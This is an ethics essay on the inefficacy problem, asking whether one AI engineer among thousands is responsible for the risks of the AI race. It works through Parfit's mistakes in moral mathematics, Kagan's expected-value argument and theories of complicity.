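# Inefficacy, Overdetermination and Complicity: The Responsibility of One AI Researcher Among Thousands

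## The problem of one contributor among thousands

An engineer who helps to build advanced AI may think that the race to build it could end in catastrophe, but also believe that the race would go on without her. If she is right that it would go on, it is hard to say what is wrong with her taking part. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, the difficulty of saying why an act that contributes to a collective harm is wrong if it makes no difference. A collective harm is one that many people's acts produce together, though no single act seems to change the outcome. An act makes a difference if the outcome would have been better or worse without it.

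Most of the literature is about more ordinary cases. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* gives the examples of driving while the climate warms, buying conventional coffee rather than fair trade, and voting in a national election. In each case, a person can say "it won't make a difference whether or not I do X" and conclude that she has no reason to do X.

The engineer is a simplified, invented figure. She is one of 5,000 technical staff who advance AI capabilities (what the systems can do) at several competing companies. All 5,000 are equally productive, so the example does not depend on her having a rare talent. She could find other work. She believes that the race carries a serious risk of catastrophe and that it would continue much as before if she resigned.

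### Two beliefs held together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025 because he thought he might do some good there. Before joining, he wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He could see only one kind of viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which was that someone else might develop it anyway.

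Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's systems, gave the best-known version of the second belief when he left Google in 2023. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him telling the *New York Times*, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was worried mainly that bad actors would misuse the technology. He called the idea that someone else would have done the work "the normal excuse", which suggests that he had doubts about it. One engineer among 5,000 can believe they are replaceable more easily than a founder of the field can.

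The most recent evidence comes from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research, there and at OpenAI, on how to train AI models, a job close to the engineer's. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed then backed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Hubinger was worried about future systems and thought the risk from present models low, according to *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (Financial Express, 2026). The same article quoted Coxon on why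 his colleagues carry on: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

Coxon left for a different kind of reason. According to Queally's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he did not want to participate in the rush. A person can have that reason without believing that his departure will slow anything down.

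These statements come from individuals, several of whom work on safety, and do not show how common it is to hold both beliefs. A July 2026 letter gives some idea of how many people hold one of them. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

Kagan (2011), a philosopher who defends the view that consequences alone make acts right or wrong, describes the general structure of such cases. Many people are able to perform an act of a certain kind, and if enough of them do so the results will be bad overall. Yet it seems to make no difference to the outcome whether any one of them does it. The trouble this causes comes out most clearly as three claims, each of which is plausible taken alone:

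1. The group's conduct is wrong because of its results.
2. No member's act changes those results.
3. An act is wrong on account of results only if it changes them.

Suppose the 5,000 staff together cause a catastrophe, and what they do is wrong for that reason. The catastrophe would still happen if any one of them were absent, so the engineer does nothing wrong on account of it. The same reasoning applies to every other member of staff. It follows that the staff together commit an enormous wrong, but none of them individually does wrong by contributing to it.

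The clash arises only if we also assume that a group's conduct consists of what its members do, so that if the conduct is wrong, at least some of their acts are wrong too. Most writers on the problem take this assumption for granted. A few do not, and they can avoid the clash by rejecting it.

There are two common reasons for believing that no member's act changes the results, and people often conflate them. One is overdetermination, in which more acts occur than the harm requires, so it would have happened even if any one of them had not. If 1,000 people take a shortcut across a lawn that 200 would have ruined, the lawn would look just as bad had any one of them walked round. The other is pre-emption, in which one act causes the harm but a substitute would have caused it otherwise, as when a guest takes the last slice of cake a moment before someone else reaches for it. Hinton's remark is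 about pre-emption. The engineer can appeal to both, since her 4,999 colleagues may be more than the race needs and her employer may also replace her.

The claim that an act's results can make it wrong only if the act changes those results is appealing for a different reason. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, traces the appeal to control. We find out what a person controls by comparing what happens if she acts with what happens if she does not, while holding everyone else's conduct fixed. It seems unfair to judge her by anything beyond that difference.

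### What the main replies give up

Some philosophers, of whom Kagan is the best known, reject the claim that no member's act changes the results. Kagan argues that many small contributions must cross a threshold somewhere, so each one has some chance of setting off the harm. On this view, what matters is an act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 prize has an expected value of 50 cents, though it will almost certainly win nothing.) Since an act that might change the results may not actually change them, Kagan also has to loosen the claim about wrongness a little, so that an act can be wrong because it *might* change the results for the worse. If he is right, the engineer is entitled to say only that her work probably makes no difference, which may not be enough when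 the stakes are this high.

A larger and more varied group of philosophers hold that an act can be wrong because of a bad outcome even if it made no difference to that outcome. Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* set the terms of the modern debate, proposed that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness. Christopher Kutz holds that someone who joins in a collective action, intending to do her part, becomes one of its authors. This is a theory of complicity, which means responsibility for a wrong that one takes part in or contributes to without being its principal author. For example, someone who keeps watch while a friend steals a bicycle is complicit in the theft.

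Nefsky doubts that such replies work as they stand. If the engineer's work does nothing to bring about the catastrophe, it is unclear why she belongs to the group that causes it. Even if she does belong, it is unclear why membership makes her act wrong, rather than merely connecting her with something regrettable. Nefsky later argues, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), that moral considerations such as participation can only build on an account of what the individual act helps to achieve.

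In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky briefly sets out her own answer, that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many people who vote for a candidate think that their vote does something towards a victory, but not because they expect it to decide the election. Nefsky believes that they have seen something true, though she accepts that not every causal contribution counts as help and that it is hard to say which ones do. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards. No reply of this kind is generally accepted.

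The remaining philosophers keep the second and third claims and so accept that the individual does no wrong. They may still criticise the group, but they don't infer that its members acted wrongly. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues this about driving a fuel-hungry car for pleasure on a sunny Sunday, and Frank Jackson about cases in which each of two people would have done the whole harm alone. Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, defends a limited version. He sees no problem in excusing me if everybody else is certain to bring about the harm whatever I do, because the fault lies with them. But he thinks a moral theory would be discredited by a case in which everyone follows it correctly and they still produce a disaster together.

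That limit matters for the engineer. If her 4,999 colleagues are reckless and would race whatever anyone said, Chappell's verdict that she may carry on has some force. But suppose they are like her, each staying because the others will stay. Each is right about what the rest will do, and the reasoning that excuses her implies that they all act rightly, even though their work leads to catastrophe. The July letter suggests that her real counterparts have a fair number of colleagues like this.

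Another solution in the literature is of little use here. Spiekermann works with four propositions instead of three because he is interested in cases where each contribution adds something real but too slight for anyone to feel, such as a tiny increase in an electric current. One of his propositions is that an act is wrong only if someone experiences the harm it does or may do, and a philosopher can solve his version of the problem by denying it. In the engineer's case, the doubt is whether the work brings an AI catastrophe any closer, not whether people would notice one.

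### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from how much blame the person who did it deserves. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has acted wrongly, but few people would blame her. Someone who puts sugar in a neighbour's tea, believing it to be poison, deserves blame even though the sugar does no harm. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have found out, what pressure they were under and what they were trying to do.

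The engineer might be doing wrong but deserve little blame, because she has decent but misleading evidence that her company makes the race safer. Or her work might change nothing, while her willingness to gamble with other people's lives still reflects badly on her. The inefficacy problem is about whether her act is wrong, so neither of these judgments about her settles it.

Hinton's word "excuse" blurs the distinction between excusing an act and justifying it. Philosophers use "excuse" for something that reduces the blame for a wrong act, and "justification" for something that shows the act was not wrong. "Somebody else would have done it" is an attempt to justify the act, though people who say it don't always mean to claim that much.

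Kutz adds that a person can owe some response for a harm without having acted wrongly. In his example, as Nefsky retells it, two people go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. The one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but it was his picnic too, and he may owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost. So an argument that the engineer is accountable for the harm the race causes may not show that she should resign.

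### Is the race harmful at all?

Everything so far assumes that the race does more harm than good, or can be expected to. Many people reject this premise, including some who take the dangers seriously.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale. The researchers present the figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human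 extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, well below what Hubinger fears for a single decade. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that some critics dismiss the warnings altogether as a way for companies to advertise how powerful their products are.

Even a 3 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 240 million deaths in expectation, so the low probability does not make the risk negligible. But that figure covers AI built at any speed. The harm of the *race* is only the extra risk that comes from building AI in competition and in a hurry, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

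People who defend continued development mostly give one of three reasons, which NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* sets out. The first is that the benefits outweigh the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 10 to 25 percent, but he also promises a world without poverty or disease. If the benefits of the race did outweigh its risks, the premise would fail. But the alternative to racing could be the same technology some years later, rather than no AI at all, and then the defender has to show that the harm from delay would outweigh the added safety. Delay would plainly harm someone who will die of a disease that AI might have cured in time. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a delay of at least a few years would probably benefit even people who care only about their own lifetimes.

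Another reason is that researchers cannot learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them. That supports building some advanced systems, but not obviously having thousands of people at rival companies build them as fast as they can.

The last reason is that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be the most careful developer. This argument is the hardest to classify, because those who make it usually agree that the race is dangerous but claim that their own company's part in it lowers the danger. If that is true of the engineer's company, her work may do good on balance, and she needs no argument from inefficacy to defend it. But it cannot be true of every company, since only one can be the most careful. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point out that each company can regard itself as responsible while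 the race as a whole remains irresponsible. Coxon worked at two of the leading companies and thought that neither was acting responsibly. Carlsmith thought Anthropic's effect on the world was more likely good than bad, but he was less confident of this than he would have liked.

The philosophical arguments cannot settle whether the race does more harm than good in expectation, and any conclusion they support about the engineer depends on the answer. If it does, and her work helps drive it, the question is whether she can defend herself by saying that the race would go on without her. If the race is good on balance, she has no collective harm to answer for, and whether she makes a difference mainly affects how much credit she can take.

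## Parfit on shares, small chances and tiny effects

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that people who think their own contribution makes no difference are often wrong, because they make mistakes about the numbers. He worried about the practical consequences of these mistakes. Clean air and healthy fish stocks depend on people restraining themselves even though each person loses more than he gains by doing so. People who care enough about others will still restrain themselves, but not if they think it achieves nothing.

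Chapter 3 of the book describes five mistakes in what Parfit calls "moral mathematics":

1. Crediting each member of a group with an equal share of whatever the group brings about (the "share-of-the-total view").
2. Assuming that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that one act matter, and never those of a set of acts.
3. Ignoring small chances, when they would affect very many people or when people take them very many times.
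4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

In the unfinished paper *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the item about sets of acts, which he had introduced to deal with overdetermination and co-ordination problems. The other four are errors about how much one person's act does, so any of them could be why the engineer believes she makes no difference.

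### Dividing the total

Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft and floodwater is rising. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all hundred. Four people will be there whatever you do. You could join them as a fifth, or go somewhere else and save ten other people by yourself.

On the share-of-the-total view, if you and four other rescuers save a hundred people in a mine, each of you saves twenty. If you could instead save ten other people elsewhere, you should still go to the mine, because twenty is more than ten. But the other four can save the hundred without you, so 110 people survive if you save the ten, and only 100 if you go to the mine.

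Someone who likes the idea of shares could try to repair it by subtracting what you take from other people's shares. If you stay away from the mine, each of the four rescuers there has a share of 25 lives. If you join them, each of their shares falls by five, to 20, so they lose 20 altogether. Subtracting that from your own share of 20 leaves zero, which is the right answer.

Parfit then changes the example so that the repair fails. Now only three other people can get to the mine, and the lift will not move without you. You could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share at the mine would be 25 lives, so even the repaired view implies that you should go elsewhere and let the 100 miners die. To get the right answer, you would also have to count the 25 lives that each of the other three can save only because you are there, which brings your total to 100. The same goes for each of the others,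 so the four of you would be credited with 400 lives for a rescue that saved 100.

Parfit accepts this, because each of you did save a hundred people with the help of the rest. But the idea of a share no longer plays any part. You only need to compare what happens if you go with what happens if you don't.

This comparison departs from the ordinary meaning of "benefit" and "harm". Suppose you can save either one man's life or another man's arm, and you know that somebody else will save the life if you don't. Most people would say that you benefit the first man if you save his life. Parfit says that, for the purpose of deciding what to do, you don't benefit him, since he would have lived anyway, so you should save the arm.

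Suppose the race will cause 50 million deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Dividing them equally among the 5,000 staff assigns 10,000 deaths to the engineer, whether her work was indispensable or useless. If the race would go exactly the same way without her, she is in the position of the fifth rescuer, and the number of deaths does not depend on her. If the race somehow needed all 5,000 staff, her resignation alone would prevent all 50 million deaths.

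The figure of 10,000 would be right in one situation, when each person adds the same amount however many others there are. As Parfit points out, the effect of one more person then equals the average effect. Whether AI research works like that is a question of fact that division can't settle.

So her critics cannot show that she acts wrongly by dividing the harm by 5,000, and she cannot excuse herself by saying that she is only 0.02 percent of the workforce. Equal shares may be a fair way to divide the cost of compensation, but her share doesn't determine whether she should resign.

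Some philosophers doubt that Parfit could consistently reject shares and also hold, as he did in 1984, that belonging to a jointly harmful set can make an act wrong. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Eggleston argues that the claim about sets makes mere participation matter morally, and that this is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. If it doesn't matter morally whether you join rescuers who don't need you, it is hard to see why it should matter whether you join wrongdoers who don't need you. Parfit later withdrew the claim about sets, which removes the inconsistency but also removes one way of criticising an engineer whose work is superfluous.

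### Small chances

In a US presidential election, a voter in a large swing state has roughly a one in 100 million chance of deciding who wins. Parfit takes this figure from several earlier writers and warns that the chance is hard to estimate. Many people round such a chance down to zero and conclude that nobody can justify voting by its consequences.

Parfit instead works out the expected value. He supposes that one candidate would be better for Americans on average, after subtracting the losses of those who would do worse, and he takes the population to be 200 million. Then:

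expected value of voting = (average benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million − cost of voting

The first part equals twice the average benefit. So if voting takes $20 worth of your time and trouble, your vote is worth casting as long as electing the better candidate would be worth more than $10 to the average American. You would have to be quite cynical about politics to think the difference between the candidates is smaller than that.

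The calculation works only for someone who cares about other people. Your own expected gain from the same vote would be $10 divided by 100 million, or a hundred-thousandth of a cent. The calculation also depends on the chance of casting the deciding vote. In a state where one party always wins easily, that chance is far lower than one in 100 million, and the benefit to the country might not be large enough to make up for it.

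In Parfit's other example, a nuclear engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake that kills a million people. The engineer should take this risk seriously because the expected number of deaths is one, though Parfit allows that it may make no sense to worry about the same chance of causing a single death.

A tiny chance can also matter because people take it many times. Suppose that each of many components in a reactor has a one in a million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If designers ignored all chances of that size, there would soon be a catastrophe. 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each would run the risk 100,000 times a day. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten days would be about 63 percent.

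Parfit observes that we either fear tiny risks too much, like people who refuse to fly, or too little, like people who don't wear seat belts. He thinks nobody can feel the right amount of fear, so we have to correct our emotions by reasoning.

Both parts of the nuclear example apply to the AI engineer if her work has any chance of tipping the outcome. If that chance is one in a million and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, her work causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. If all 5,000 staff ignore a chance of that size, together they ignore a chance of about 1 in 200 that one of them will tip the outcome.

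But the one in a million is invented, and it is easy to replace it with the wrong number. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is the probability that AI kills everyone. The engineer needs to know how much her resignation would lower that probability, and the amount might be extremely small or zero. A voter has good reason to think that his chance of deciding the election is above zero, because officials count the votes and a majority of one is enough. The AI race has no official count, and Parfit's argument applies only once you have a small probability to work with.

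The argument also applies to good outcomes. The engineer may believe that her work has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, perhaps by keeping a careful company ahead of a reckless one. She should count that chance at its full value too, but she can't consistently do so while treating the small risk that her work does harm as zero.

### Effects too small to notice

Parfit accepts that his argument about imperceptible effects is more open to dispute than his argument about small chances. A very small chance is obviously still a chance, but it is less obvious that a benefit or harm nobody can perceive is still a benefit or harm. He starts with effects that are trivial but perceptible.

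Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. The total is 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour, even though most people would think that two seconds is too little to matter morally. The driver may have saved himself only ten minutes. If most people drive to save themselves time, they will all lose a lot of time every day. The example doesn't require anyone to believe in imperceptible harm, since people lose the time whether or not they notice it.

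Parfit thinks ordinary morality goes wrong here because it suits small communities. In a village, a person who does a lot of harm nearly always does it to somebody in particular, who then has a serious complaint. In a large modern society, a person can do just as much harm in total without giving anyone a serious complaint.

Effects that nobody can perceive are harder. Parfit credits a story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover as the source of his own examples of them. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel uneasy about this, so each takes one baked bean from every bowl instead. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a detectable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

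In Parfit's Drops of Water, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart, and the wounded men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, or about half a millilitre. The water will relieve the men's pain but will not affect their health.

Suppose that a hundred people have poured in their pints, so that each man will get at least a tenth of a pint, and that no man could notice another thousandth of a pint. If imperceptible effects do not count, the benefit to the men gives none of the other 900 people a reason to contribute. But if all 900 keep their water, the men get only a tenth of what they could have had.

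Your pint gives every man a tiny amount of water. Parfit rejects the view that each pint amounts to a full pint for one man, because no man would have gone without if you had kept yours.

In the Harmless Torturers, Parfit applies the same idea to harm. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim, who is already in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any one turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. Nobody would accept that the torturer does nothing wrong just because each turn is imperceptible.

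The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit holds that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

### Can a pain get worse without anyone noticing?

Many people will object that a pain nobody can notice is not a pain. On this view, if a victim feels no difference when one more torturer presses his button, that torturer has not harmed him.

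Parfit answers that the objector must assume a wounded man's pain cannot become less bad unless he can notice the change. One more contribution makes no noticeable difference, so on this assumption his pain when 101 people have contributed is at least as bad as when 100 had. His pain with 102 contributions is at least as bad as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. The second assumption, which looks harmless, is that "at least as bad as" is transitive. This means that if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. It follows that a man who drinks a full pint is in at least as much pain as if he had drunk only a tenth of a pint. This is absurd, so at least one of the two assumptions is false.

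Parfit gives up the assumption that pain cannot change without the person noticing. He thinks what matters morally about a pain is how much you mind it, or how strongly you want it to stop. You can mind it slightly more without being able to tell, just as people make small errors when they report other experiences.

An objector can keep that assumption if he gives up transitivity. But then he has to accept that a long series of acts can make a victim's pain much worse even though no act in the series makes it worse at all. He will need to criticise the acts for what they do together, so he still cannot say that an act is innocent whenever nobody notices its effects. (Kagan denies that there are cases of this kind, because he thinks that at some point one more turn of the switch must make a difference that the victim would report.)

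Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument for it weak. She asks how anyone could know that comparisons between pains are transitive if people can be wrong about how bad their own pain is. The question is reasonable, but it does not help the torturers much, because a person who gives up transitivity still has to condemn what they do.

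### What makes each torturer's act wrong

Parfit considered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that each adds a little to the suffering of each of a thousand people, which is a great deal in total. The other is that each belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering.

Parfit tested them with another case. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button, which has the same effect as one press on a normal day. If he acts wrongly, it cannot be because of what he does together with other torturers, since he is acting alone. In 1984 Parfit was inclined to think that this man does act wrongly, but recommended the explanation about groups because fewer people would dispute it.

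He later became more confident. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, describes how Parfit rewrote the passage for a later printing to ask how it could matter whether the rest of the pain came from other people or from nature. In his 1988 paper, Parfit makes the point with a torturer's nephew, who visits on a holiday and finds the machines already halfway up. His uncle tells him lightning caused it. The nephew has as much reason not to press the button as he would if his uncle's colleagues had done it.

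McMahan agrees about this but thinks the total amount of suffering cannot be the whole explanation. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, as the torturers do, except that no two of them share a victim, so a million people each suffer one mild annoyance. Each of the thousand causes as much suffering in total as each torturer, but what they do is plainly less serious. McMahan thinks this is because each torturer knowingly adds to a very great harm that particular individuals suffer.

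If he is right, the engineer cannot defend herself by saying that most of the danger comes from other companies. Adding to a danger that other people created could be as bad as adding to one that arose naturally. But McMahan's and Parfit's explanations both assume that the act adds something.

The torturers are also an awkward model for her because her work on AI might slightly change how fast the race goes, and through that the probability of a catastrophe, rather than how much pain a catastrophe causes each victim. Shrader-Frechette recommends thinking about most real cases in terms of added risk. Scientists can estimate how likely a given exposure to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, is to cause liver cancer, though they usually cannot tell whether it caused a particular patient's cancer. A person who breathes in a small dose may feel nothing and never fall ill, but whoever exposed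 him has still increased his risk.

The engineer's effect on the race could be like that. If progress were proportional to the number of staff, a year of her work would bring the next stage of AI forward by less than two hours, which nobody would notice. But if she helps shorten the time people have to make AI safe, she may still raise the risk to everyone by a tiny amount, and the reasoning about small chances would then apply to her.

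### What the engineer could mean by "I make no difference"

She might only mean that she is one of 5,000. In that case she is dividing the total, which doesn't show whether she makes a difference. To find that out, she would need to know how the race would go if she left, including whether her employer would fill her post and whether hiring her replacement would slow work elsewhere.

More likely, she thinks her work will almost certainly change nothing. That may be true, but it is no defence if the remaining chance is large enough given how many people a catastrophe would kill. Whether it is a defence depends on how much her resignation would reduce the probability of a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be.

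Or she may think that her contribution is real but far too slight for anyone to notice. The bandits reason this way about the beans, and she would have to show that her contribution is nothing at all, not merely slight.

Parfit accepts that a contribution can make no difference. In one version of the desert example, the cart can hold only a thousand pints and is already full when you arrive. If you pour in your pint, a pint will run down the drain and the wounded men will get the same amount of water. You therefore have no reason to add it. The engineer would be in this position if the companies already had more staff than they could use, or if an equally good replacement would do the same work on the same day and leave no gap anywhere else. She could then say that her work makes no difference without making a mistake about shares, small chances or tiny effects. But she would have to be very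 sure that she is in this position, because if there is even a 1 percent chance that her work would make a difference, she should count 1 percent of that difference.

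## Kagan's expected-value reply

The only defence Parfit leaves the engineer is that her work adds nothing, like a pint of water poured into a full cart. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people who contribute to a collective harm can rarely justify this claim.

Kagan holds that consequences alone make acts right or wrong, a view called consequentialism. Critics often object that it would let us harm one person for the greater good. Consequentialists can dismiss this objection because the results are better. The inefficacy problem is harder for them to dismiss because here the critics also appeal to results.

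Kagan wants to solve the problem without adding anything to the theory. He considers one such addition, giving groups duties of their own, but doubts that it would settle what an individual should do when her own duty conflicts with the group's.

### Two ways for small acts to add up

In a triggering case, harm occurs, or rises by a step, once the number of acts reaches a threshold. Kagan describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The stock can recover if a few people each catch one fish too many, but it collapses if several dozen do. Most of the extra catches make no difference, but the one that reaches the threshold triggers the collapse.

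In an imperceptible-difference case, each act changes something too slightly for anyone to notice, but many such acts together do noticeable harm. Suppose thousands of factories release smoke that darkens the sky. Each factory's smoke spreads so widely that nobody ever has more than one of its particles in view, and one particle doesn't change how the sky looks.

It isn't always obvious which kind a case is, and some may be mixtures. Kagan suspects that many supposed imperceptible-difference cases are really triggering cases. A poison that seems to work gradually might do nothing until a certain number of molecules have built up in the body.

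### The calculation for triggering cases

Suppose that *n* people act and one of their acts triggers the whole harm, which has size *B*. Acting also brings benefits that total *g*, and each person's act produces an equal part of them. Nobody knows whose act is the trigger, so each person has a 1 in *n* chance of causing the harm and is certain to produce a benefit of *g/n*. Compared with not acting:

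expected value of one act = (1/*n*) × (*g/n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*g/n*) = *g/n* − *B/n*

This is negative whenever *B* is greater than *g*, in other words whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

Kagan's printed formula adds *B* and comes out as *g/n* + *B/n*. That is correct only if *B* is negative, but he also writes that *B* is greater than *g*, which treats it as positive. In this report, *B* is the size of the harm, so the formula subtracts it.

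Suppose that 40 villagers each take an extra fish worth $5 from the lake, and the collapse costs the village $100,000. Each villager has a 1 in 40 chance of causing the collapse, which is an expected loss of $2,500, so the expected value of taking the fish is −$2,495. If there were four thresholds, each causing a quarter of the damage, each villager would be four times as likely to trigger a loss a quarter of the size, and the expected value would be the same.

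Most people who act in this way do no harm and some good, so Kagan words his verdict carefully. He writes that consequentialism "condemns" acts with negative expected value and that people should not do them, but he does not call them wrong or forbidden. He also does not explain what justifies condemning an act that turns out well.

### Buying a chicken

In Kagan's main example, a supermarket butcher sells chickens from a factory farm. Kagan assumes that each chicken suffers more on the farm than a customer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. If the butcher ordered another chicken after every sale, each purchase would do more harm than good.

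Real butchers don't watch individual sales that closely, but if they ignored sales altogether, they would run out of chickens or have to throw away rotting ones. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25 and the butcher orders a new crate at every 25th sale. Kagan imagines a light on the counter that is normally green, turns yellow after 24 sales and flashes red at the 25th. When the light is green, you know that your purchase won't trigger an order, but when it is yellow, you know that buying a chicken will lead a farm to raise and slaughter another 25.

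There is no such light, so you know only that you have a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. The expected result is the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher had phoned the farm about your purchase alone.

You don't need to know the size of the crate. If the butcher orders 144 chickens at every 144th sale, your chance of triggering an order is smaller, but the order is correspondingly larger. Wholesalers and farms have thresholds too, which make the chance even smaller and the possible effect even larger. Kagan needs only the effect to grow roughly as much as the chance shrinks, and he thinks it will, since a butcher who regularly ordered many more chickens than he sold would soon go out of business.

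Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that the argument has some margin for error. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one has negative expected value even if the purchase is expected to cause only about a hundredth of a chicken's suffering.

### Why the size of the cohort matters

Kagan then corrects a mistake in the story about the light. Suppose that exactly 25 people buy a chicken today. The last of them makes the light flash red, but if any of the other 24 had stayed at home, there would have been only 24 sales and no order. So each of the 25 purchases is pivotal, meaning that the order depended on it. Likewise, if exactly 150 people buy, all 150 purchases are pivotal, because 149 sales would have led to five crates instead of six.

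Now suppose 67 people buy. The butcher orders two crates, and he would also have ordered two after 66 sales. Nobody is pivotal, not even the 50th customer, who made the light flash red. If she had walked past, the next customer would have been the 50th.

Whether you are pivotal therefore depends on the size of the whole cohort, Kagan's word for everyone who buys a chicken at that shop that day. You are pivotal only if the cohort is an exact multiple of 25. Without special information, you have to treat every remainder from 0 to 24 as equally likely. Your chance of being pivotal is again 1 in 25, and the expected result is still one chicken.

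As with Parfit's rescuers, the differences that individuals make don't add up to the total. On a day with 150 buyers, each makes a difference of 25 chickens. These differences add up to 3,750 chickens, but the butcher orders only 150. On most days the individual differences add up to zero. They average one chicken per buyer only over many days with varying numbers of buyers.

The same correction applies to the lake. If 40 villagers each take one extra fish, any one of them could have prevented the collapse only if it took all 40 extra fish to cause it. The chance of that is 1 in 40 if the fatal number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40. If the villagers had good reason to think that 20 extra fish were enough, each would have little chance of being pivotal. Nefsky and Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, raise their objections at this point.

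### Fifty engineering improvements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering and research, and counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. An engineering improvement might be faster training code or a fix that stops training from crashing.

Suppose each full block of 50 such improvements brings a model's release forward by 30 days, and any left over have no effect. The engineer makes one improvement that nobody else would have made in her place, and she has no idea how many there will be in total. So she has a 1 in 50 chance of bringing the release forward by 30 days, and the expected effect is 0.6 days, or a little over 14 hours.

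If the final count is 212, her improvement makes no difference, since 211 also contains four full blocks. If the count is exactly 200, every contributor is pivotal, because one fewer improvement would have delayed the release by 30 days. If she makes three improvements, the expected effect is 1.8 days. If she makes 50, she is certain to bring the release forward by 30 days, whatever her colleagues do.

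The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are far too high to be realistic. If each of the 5,000 staff made one improvement, they would bring releases forward by 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

Whether those 0.6 days count against her work or in its favour depends on whether releasing the model earlier does harm on balance.

Real improvements also differ greatly in size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied changes that have reduced the computation needed to train language models. They traced 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The figure depends on extrapolating from experiments with small models,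 but many of the other changes they tested did very little.

Some AI work may therefore be more like a lottery than like the butcher's counter. In a footnote, Kagan allows for cases in which each act has its own chance of triggering the harm, whatever other people do. If one idea in a thousand brings powerful AI forward by 600 days, working on one idea has an expected effect of 0.6 days. The size of the cohort is irrelevant in such a case, so the engineer could not use it as a defense.

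### Could every act be imperceptible?

Calculating expected value doesn't help in a pure imperceptible-difference case. If no single act makes anything worse, there is no chance of harm to count, and anyone who gains even slightly from acting has a reason to act.

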